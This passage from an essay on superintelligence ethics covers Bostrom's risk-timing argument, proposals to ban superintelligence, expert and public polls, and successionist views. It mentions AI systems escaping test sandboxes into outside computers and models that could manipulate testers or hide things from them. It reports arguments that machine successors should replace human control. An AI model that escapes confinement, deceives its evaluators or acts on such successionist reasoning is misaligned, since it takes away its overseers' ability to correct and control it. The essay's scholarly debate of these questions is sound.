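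How much this matters depends on how strongly people want humanity to have a future. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that most people care about it a great deal. He imagined telling politicians that everyone would become infertile but otherwise live out happy lives, and predicted that they would call it a catastrophe. He also pointed out that an earlier generation that applied the paper's reasoning would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. On the simplest model, a 4% chance of living 1,400 years justifies a 96% chance of extinction. If a past generation had taken that bet, people alive today would almost certainly never have been born.

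Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, and often leave later generations with large debts. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. This evidence suggests that people care less about the future than Habryka believes, but it does not show that they are indifferent to it.

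Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One reader rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. They would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader examined. Nobody has asked people whether they would make such a trade, but Bostrom's short waits depend on their refusing it.

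The same reader raised a further objection to the 97% result. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option monstrous. To anyone who cares at all about later generations, the first is even worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

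Bostrom replied that his later models replace the 97% figure, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance beforehand. The reader answered that the same problem arises in the later models at lower risks. For example, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching while the risk is still 32%. The difference between killing and allowing may excuse a bystander who does not stop the technology, but it does less to excuse the company that launches it.

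### Whether a partial result can pass as advice

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom tell critics who find the conclusion reckless that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers remember the advice to hurry. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis limited to existing people now and leaving the other half for a future that may never come.

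The paper gives this charge some support. Bostrom states the limits of his argument near the beginning and at the end, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison and Russian roulette is not. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls it "plausible". Kulveit had predicted on the forum that people would quote the slogan and the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible, and said he had no particular talent for keeping his writing on message. He defended the exercise by arguing that ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once. His earlier papers had also followed a single view to its conclusion, and he thought that view was even less like the way governments make decisions.

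That defence justifies studying the person-affecting view, but not acting on the result before combining it with the other considerations. A government that gave equal weight to this paper and to Bostrom's 2003 argument would still have to decide how to compare a few centuries of life for each living person with humanity's entire future.

Häggström also doubts that the paper reflects what living people want for themselves. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to reject even 1% and to find the question absurd. Bostrom's defenders could say that people misjudge unfamiliar gambles and would accept more risk after careful thought. Häggström considers that paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing longer lives may mean a 95% chance that everyone dies. A heart patient can refuse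 an operation that a surgeon recommends, but Häggström finds nothing in Bostrom's paper about asking the world's people for consent.

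## Calls to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and people consent

People who think the singularity is desirable only if it is guided safely, and that nobody can do so yet, should oppose building superintelligence for now. This conclusion appeared in a magazine essay in 2000 and had reached bills in the United States Congress by 2026. Many of its supporters agree that a safe superintelligence would be wonderful, but they differ over how long to wait and who should decide when the wait is over.

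### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up dangerous technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil had convinced him that intelligent machines might arrive within decades. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because each could produce things, such as microbes or tiny robots, that copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, while the newer technologies might require little more than knowledge.

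Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. He wanted inspections, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields would deprive people of the cures those fields promised. He thought that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban, and that research would otherwise go underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He would give up only specific applications, such as nanomachines able to copy themselves in the wild, and build defences against other dangers. He cited the response to computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up.

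The biological weapons ban, Joy's precedent, partly supports both him and Kurzweil. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, so a ban can fail without outsiders noticing. Yet most countries gave up these weapons without a totalitarian government forcing them to. Kurzweil's alternative is weakest for superintelligence. He conceded in the same book that no purely technical defence would hold, because a greater intelligence would get around anything a lesser one had built. He hoped that the machines would reflect the values of the society in which they were developed.

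### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance

Yudkowsky, who had once expected superintelligence to be good by default, argued the opposite with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts with how companies build AI. To make a modern system, engineers run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than specifying its goals directly. The engineers understand this procedure but not what most of the numbers do, so nobody chose any goals the system may have developed.

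The second premise is that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will want once it is far more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a liking for sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. This would have been hard to predict from watching early humans eat fruit, because sucralose did not exist and seeking sweetness had always led to the same behaviour as seeking energy. A superintelligence would likewise have options that its training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the outcomes it liked best would rarely include living, healthy people, and that it would use the Earth's resources for something else.

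Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not correct the first serious failure. Researchers can test and repair a system while it is too weak to overpower them. But the repairs must still work once the system is strong enough to do so, and if they don't, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach if something breaks in space. Space agencies have lost probes despite careful tests and a good understanding of the physics.

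The first premise closely describes current practice, but the second is more open to doubt. Del Pinal and colleagues found that changing a written constitution shifted small models' attitudes to power in roughly the expected direction, so training has some predictable influence on values. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of those models had the power to act on an unforeseen preference. The third premise depends on the size of the jump from the last system people can correct to the first they cannot. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the one before, repairs that worked on one are more likely to work on the next.

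Waiting can be justified at a much lower probability of catastrophe than the near certainty the book's title implies. Someone who gives each of the three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a catastrophe probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That is far above the limit in most of Jones's models but below the limit in some of Bostrom's.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would put all large collections of AI chips under supervision. They suggest that no one should be able to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, and accept that governments might have to destroy a secret data centre by force. They want a long halt rather than a permanent ban, and hope it would allow time to make human beings more intelligent, so that those people could then solve the safety problem. Like the singularitarians, they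 put a high value on success, but they disagree with them about how risky it would be to launch a superintelligence now.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The best-known recent call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme technological risks. The institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), set a period rather than conditions, asking laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months.

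The signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The institute's pages give totals of about 71,000 and 134,000 signatures. Many kinds of people share the worry, but few of them have special knowledge of whether AI can be made safe.

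The wording helps to explain why such a wide range of people signed. The signatories say what must happen before anyone builds superintelligence, which is the "only if" half of the claim, but not that building it would be good once both conditions hold. Bengio, who speaks of advancing safely towards superintelligence, can therefore sign alongside the actor Stephen Fry, who calls it "a frontier too far". Russell denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense, because it only requires adequate safety measures. In practice it reverses the burden of proof, since developers may now build whatever the law does not forbid, but under the prohibition they would have to wait until others were satisfied.

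Neither condition has a definition. "Scientific consensus" could mean a vote of national academies, a report by an international panel or repeated surveys of researchers. A workable test might require nine in ten qualified researchers to put the probability of catastrophe below 1%. Someone would still have to decide who was qualified, since many leading researchers work for companies that would profit from launching superintelligence, and many of the most worried researchers belong to groups that campaign against a launch.

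The signatories ask for agreement that superintelligence "will" be built safely, while *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls only for agreement that it "can" be. The declaration is a wider set of principles that appears on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page by Stop the Race to Replace Humans. One laboratory with a proven method could satisfy the weaker wording. The stronger wording requires confidence that every laboratory allowed to build superintelligence would use the method, which is a judgement about companies and governments as much as about engineering.

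Even a real consensus can rest on thin evidence. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a report on the problem judged this very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had gone ahead with the test anyway. The physicists were right, but they were still unsure of their reasoning at the time.

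"Strong public buy-in" does not specify which public must agree, or what share of it. A majority of Americans would be about 2% of the world's people. If the phrase means a global majority, no existing institution could measure it. Requiring buy-in also makes the prohibition stricter than the conditional claim as many supporters understand it, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if most people did not want it.

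### Who may accept the risk

Häggström gives the fullest argument for that second condition. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release its next model, GPT-5.

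Häggström notes three differences. The driver knows the risk, but nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new model. The benefits of AI far exceed five minutes, but the possible loss grows from four lives to eight billion. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The second is debatable, since anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing will say the benefit has grown by at least as much as the loss.

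Häggström accepts that some risk is tolerable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which he considers a great many for one product, though he hesitates to let tiny probabilities decide the matter. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases. A limit therefore has to cover all companies' releases combined.

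Häggström then asks whether medicine's rule of informed consent applies. A patient can refuse treatment, but giving each of eight billion people a veto would forbid superintelligence, along with most large engineering projects. He therefore asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In 2026 he asked for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He adds that people should have a say even if they consider extinction unlikely, because even a successful launch would transform work and society.

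One objection is that waiting also kills people who have not agreed to it. If superintelligence would soon cure ageing and disease, a ban would leave many people to die without a treatment they might have had. Suppose one passenger in the taxi will bleed to death unless it reaches a hospital in five minutes. The driver now has a far better reason to jump, but he still has to ask the other passengers, because he would be risking their lives to save someone else's. Similarly, society lets a dying patient try an experimental drug but would not let the patient's doctor put it in the water supply. The deaths from delay give people a reason to consent to superintelligence, but a company would still have to ask them.

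However, a majority vote would overrule some people, either terminally ill people who would gladly risk a launch or people unwilling to take that risk. If the majority chooses to wait, people can vote again a year later, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. But waiting is also final for anyone who will die within that year. Young children cannot vote, although they have the most years to lose if a launch fails.

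A majority vote sets a single risk limit for people whose own limits differ. Suppose 40% of voters would accept almost no risk, 35% would accept up to 2%, and 25% would accept up to 30%. A launch with a 1% risk would win 60% of the vote, and a launch with a 5% risk would win 25%. But voters need to know the risk before they can consent to it. If scientists disagree about whether it is 1% or 50%, a yes vote is weak evidence that voters accept the actual risk, so public consent depends on near-agreement among scientists.

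The American elections of November 2026 fell well short of what Häggström wanted. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

### What experts expect

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered his question about a machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial.

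In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives average answers and combines the two good outcomes.

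| Group | Response rate | Good or extremely good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
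| All 170 respondents | 31% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Attendees of conferences on general AI rated catastrophe three times as probable as the most-cited authors did. The attendees may have thought harder about the subject, or worried people may have been more likely to attend. Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted those conferences, so the overall figure of 18% depends heavily on whom they invited.

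AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed a much larger sample in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When asked instead about such a disaster resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median respondent gave 10%. These numbers are very rough, since a disaster cannot be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes combined. Respondents also disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower.

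None of this amounts to a consensus that superintelligence will be safe or that it will be fatal, but many experts agree on narrower measures. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists from 34 countries asked in October 2026 for common rules on containing AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributed the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures.

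### What Americans say when pollsters ask

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its Statement, and other organisations asked related questions after AI companies issued a series of warnings in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Other figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

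| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Not developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing AI development or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What American AI companies should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
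| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Respondents' answers depend on the options they are given. Almost half favoured a pause when the alternative was to continue, but fewer than a third wanted to stop when they could also choose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of these questions were about AI in general. Bryson Gillette asked specifically about superintelligence and found that a majority opposed building it, but did not ask whether proof of safety would change people's minds.

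Campaigners sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. In the announcement Hardin wrote, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% would include anyone who was undecided, and someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

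Many people fear AI, but even more support safety rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk they consider low.

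The second condition, public consent, is therefore far from being met in the United States. The polls are weak evidence that Americans would always refuse, because none of the questions included the possible benefits of superintelligence. A fairer test of Bostrom's argument would be to ask people, including those outside the United States, what chance of extinction they would accept for a good chance of living several centuries.

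### Whether the control problem will be solved along the way

The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that people should proceed even though nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. He distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2016 nobody could build an electric car that ran for 600 kilometres on one charge, but success was a reasonable expectation because battery research was improving steadily. There was no such basis for expecting anyone to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, since no research was leading towards it. Agar places the control problem with the battery because he expects AI progress itself to supply the solution, in which case delaying that progress would also delay safety.

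Agar's reason is that AI had learned to reason before it learned to act. Watson, an IBM computer, beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not have planned a trip to a city it named as an answer. Agar calls such systems clumsy agents and expects them to become skilful only gradually. If a clumsy machine for studying cancer decided to give people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its operators would notice and correct it. People would get many chances to teach machines morality, as parents do with children, and other machines would help restrain the few that went wrong.

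This directly challenges the claim that people get only one chance. Recent experience supports part of it, since researchers noticed when AI systems broke out of poorly secured tests and into outside computers, and some companies paused work in response. But these systems had become skilful at breaking into computers while still far from superintelligent, so AI may stop being clumsy first in the areas where mistakes do the most damage. Agar also assumes that programmers could "rewrite any offending lines of code", but systems developed through training have no such lines.

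Häggström doubts that tests would reveal when the clumsy stage had ended. Even if a model hides nothing, testers can try only a tiny share of the situations it will face. Testing is also itself a limited release, because a dangerously persuasive model could manipulate the testers, and they cannot rule this out before testing it.

Agar accepts a small risk of extinction and compares it to jogging, which briefly raises the chance of a heart attack but improves health overall. But a jogger chooses the risk and takes it alone. The comparison also works only if the risk of extinction is small, which depends on whether Agar is right about gradual correction.

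His argument does expose a difficulty for the Statement. Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until they have studied systems close to it, and a strict prohibition would stop anyone from building those systems, so the first condition might never be met. OpenAI proposed a way around this in November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on capability that would rise as safeguards improved, with the first limit depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. However, perplexity does not directly measure danger, and a series of small, permitted increases in capability could still lead to a system that nobody can monitor.

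### Enforcing a ban and living without superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to act before all these questions have answers. Miotti urged them in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills in Congress. As Landes describes them, the bills would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety review exists, ban superintelligence by law, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Both were still in committee after the November elections.

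A limit on computing is easier to check than a limit on intelligence. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 operations, but 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days. An installation of that size needs a lot of electricity and specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that required 10^25 operations would require about 4 × 10^22 five years later. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller installations.

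Bostrom warns that hardware may improve during a pause, which would add to the problem. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a third each year, the same budget buys about 18 times as much after a decade. Anyone who then broke the ban could advance very quickly. Supporters can propose restricting chip production as well, but this would make the ban more expensive and affect many harmless uses of computers.

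A ban in one country would also leave others free to continue. President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. Shared fear gives both governments a reason to sign a treaty, but each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping it. They might also disagree about the danger, and a government that puts the risk at 1% may cheat on a treaty whose terms assume a risk of 50%.

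How much a ban would sacrifice depends mostly on which benefits people can get without superintelligence. Several signatories of the Statement want AI tools that can solve particular problems, such as curing a disease, but can't outthink people at everything. Agar's examples support this hope more than they support his conclusion. He describes a program that would search data from huge numbers of patients for patterns in how cancers respond to treatment, and he notes that many of AI's benefits come from this kind of problem-solving rather than from attempts to build conscious robots.

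If narrower tools can deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, the acceptable risk of extinction falls. Suppose success with superintelligence is worth 10, extinction 0, and a future without advanced AI 1. The highest acceptable risk is then 90%. If narrow tools supply half of the gain, the future without superintelligence is worth 5.5 and the limit drops to 45%. If they supply nine-tenths, it drops to 9%.

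Nobody knows which of these fractions is realistic. A narrow tool might find new cancer drugs within a few years, but ageing involves so many connected processes that slowing it could require a much more general system. The legal boundary between narrow and general systems is also hard to draw, because a general system can help design narrow ones, and a narrow tool for biology might need more than 10^25 operations. People who are old or ill now would suffer most of the harm if the narrower tools came too late.

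## The view that machine successors would be good even without human control

Some scientists and philosophers hold the successor view, often called successionism, that a future run by machines could be as good as one run by people, or better. They reject the assumption, made by supporters of a prohibition, that it would be a disaster if machines took control of the future from humans. If the successor view is right, losing control need not mean losing anything of value, and efforts to keep people in charge may have the wrong goal.

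The young Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion because he expected any superintelligence to discover objective morality and act on it. Most successionists do not need that assumption because they appeal to the machines' ancestry, the direction of evolution, or how good the machines' lives would be. The orthogonality thesis alone therefore does not refute them.

### Descent

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the argument from descent in *Mind Children* (1988). People pass on culture as well as genes, and he expected machines to become able to carry on human culture without human bodies. He compared this to a theory that life began as self-copying clay crystals, which helped to build the carbon-based molecules that later replaced them. Moravec thought people would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents. He wrote that "very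 little need be lost in this passing of the torch", because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Language models fit this description better than the robots of 1988 did, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a machine can inherit human knowledge without inheriting human values, and it could preserve that knowledge while killing the people it came from. Moravec's comparison with parents also leaves out that children normally take their parents' place only after the parents die.

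### Evolution and cosmic progress

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, announced a 2023 talk with the words "We should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single body runs the world or could decide for everyone, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

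These steps support a forecast but don't show that the result would be good. Sutton gave a separate reason to value it, by placing AI in a history of the universe that runs from dust to stars, then to living things that copy themselves, and finally to things that minds design. He said people could choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. That choice can change people's feelings about the machines without changing how the machines treat them.

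Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, bases its case on physics. Its founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) draws on a theory that matter in a flow of energy tends to organise itself to use up more of that energy. The founders see life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency, and want people to go along with it. They say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Others who share the movement's enthusiasm, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, do not go this far. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen welcomed rapid progress because he expected it to serve people.

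Using up energy quickly doesn't make something good, as a forest fire shows. Being favoured by selection doesn't make it good either, because evolution favours whatever spreads, which has included parasites as well as parents who love their children. If competition among machines favoured those that seized the most resources, people would need some other reason to admire the winners.

Successionists can fairly reply that evolution produced human values too. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. These points weaken the claim that only a future shaped by human wishes could be good, but they don't show that the winners of the next round of selection would have better values.

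### Greater welfare

The philosopher Derek Shiller offers a more direct moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, including a capacity for much better lives than ours. Shiller concludes that, if so, "we should engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to them. This would not require killing anyone, since people could stop having children.

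Other writers had imagined similar futures. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* lists scenarios including enhanced humans, certain kinds of simulation, and "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, consider such futures highly positive. Hedonium is a hard test of Shiller's principle because a galaxy of it might contain more pleasure than any civilisation but no friendship, curiosity or achievement. Someone who values those things for their own sake can accept that welfare is important and still object to replacing a civilisation with hedonium.

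Shiller's argument also depends on the two populations competing for the same resources. They would compete on one planet, but much less in space. Leaving the Sun and its planets to people would deprive machine successors of about one ten-trillionth of the Virgo Supercluster, on Bostrom's 2003 figures. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests a bargain of this kind, in which current human values govern the surrounding region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. If such a bargain is available, the great value of artificial lives is a reason to create them, but hardly a reason for people to die out.

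### When replacement no longer counts against building

If success (G) is worth 2, not building (B) is worth 1 and an empty world (L) is worth 0, the formula (G − B)/(G − L) sets the highest acceptable risk at 50%. If the machines' lives make the world they take over worth 1.2 instead of 0, the limit rises to 1/0.8, or 125%. No probability can exceed 100%, so launching would be better than not building even if the machines were certain to replace humans. Guidance would still improve the result from 1.2 to 2, but launching would not have to wait for it.

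If Shiller's argument is right, replacement by machines may be better than even a success that leaves people in control. Suppose that success is worth 2 and replacement is worth 3. A launch with a 10% chance of replacement is then worth 2.1 on average, and a launch with a 90% chance is worth 2.9. Safety work that kept people in control would therefore make the expected outcome worse.

These results depend on counting the machines. On a person-affecting view, beings who will exist only if people build them add nothing to L, and everyone now alive still dies or loses control. Successionists therefore need an impersonal view, but that view weakens the case for building successors soon. A delay of a few decades loses very little value on it, because people who wait can still create excellent successors later. Successionists also can't easily use Bostrom's 2026 argument that delay deprives living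 people of a cure for ageing, because it counts only the living, for whom replacement is the bad outcome.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about the future of intelligence, accepts that machines should eventually take over, but only if they are what he calls worthy successors. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025, where, according to *Wired*, he said that a successor must have consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he meant the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience. He described his cause as "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure that it was going in the right direction.

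Faggella's position therefore brings back a condition. Let q be the chance that machines that replace people are worthy, S the value of the future if they are, and F its value if they are not. The average value of replacement is

L = qS + (1 − q)F,

and L is greater than B only if

q > (B − F)/(S − F).

Using invented values, the table shows how sure people would need to be that the machines were worthy before they could ignore the risk of replacement.

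| Assumption | S | F | B | Lowest q at which replacement beats not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthy successors double the value of the future | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Worthy successors make it ten times as good | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Unworthy successors cause great suffering | 10 | −8 | 1 | 50% |
| People can wait and still create worthy successors later | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 95% |

F can be negative even if the machines feel nothing. If a worthless machine civilisation expanded into regions where other intelligent life would have developed, it would destroy a great deal that human extinction alone would have left intact.

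On this view, guidance matters because it can make a worthy successor more likely. It would mean learning which machines are conscious, what makes their lives good, and how to give them goals that lead to more such lives, but it wouldn't require making them obedient. However, because a successor takes over permanently, someone who wants a worthy one may need more certainty before launch than someone who wants a safe tool.

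### What Christiano asked about unaligned AI

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some unaligned AIs, meaning ones that are not trying to do what their operators want, might still make good successors. He called the question of which ones "my best guess for the highest impact question in moral philosophy right now". An answer would give people a fallback in case alignment proved too difficult.

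Christiano distinguished two easily confused properties that a machine might have. The first is being a moral patient, meaning a being whose suffering or happiness matters for its own sake. The second is having preferences that people would regard as good to satisfy. A blissfully happy machine that wanted to cover every planet in concrete would have only the first. Christiano thought the long-run future depends mostly on the second, because a machine's preferences determine what it does with everything it controls. Happy minds that appeared only as a by-product of some other goal would probably be rare, since nobody would be trying to create them.

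He also rejected the common feeling that people should be glad for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AI to children, when comparing it to the companies people create would be just as accurate. With companies in mind, one might picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, rather than distant minds making strange new art. Neither picture is evidence about real machines, but the PepsiCo example shows how much the more hopeful picture depends on comparing AI to children.

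Christiano described a plan that he considered implausible to show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor. People would simulate an Earth and rerun evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own. They would then show its members the real world and hand over control to them. The successors would run on computers, so they could think far faster than people and would survive an ecological disaster. They would also find it easier to control any AI they built, because it would not think so much faster than they did.

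Part of the reason to hand over control is reciprocity. People might be in such a simulation, or might have been born into the other civilisation, and would then want the simulation's makers to be generous. A civilisation that would be generous to others is therefore a better candidate. Tests inside the simulation could help to identify one, although its members might behave well only because they suspected that someone was watching.

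The handover still has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose that success under human control is worth 10 and extinction 0. An attempt at alignment with a 90% chance of success and a 10% risk of extinction is worth 9 on average, so handing over is better only if the other civilisation's future is worth more than 9. It might be, if its members had love, curiosity and a sense of fairness, but the case for trusting them would then depend on their sharing much of what people value. Rerunning evolution would also repeat hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering, if the simulated animals could feel.

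### Whether the machines would feel anything

A civilisation of unconscious machines might build great cities and prove great theorems with nobody to enjoy them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a society a "Disneyland without children". If value requires experience, this society would have none, even if it descended from humanity.

Moravec answered that a person is a pattern, and that the material carrying the pattern does not matter. He imagined a robot surgeon who works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The surgeon writes a program that imitates each layer, lets the patient switch between the layer and the program, and removes the layer once the patient can't tell the difference. At the end, the patient's mind runs on a computer. If the patient's consciousness survived each step, machines can be conscious.

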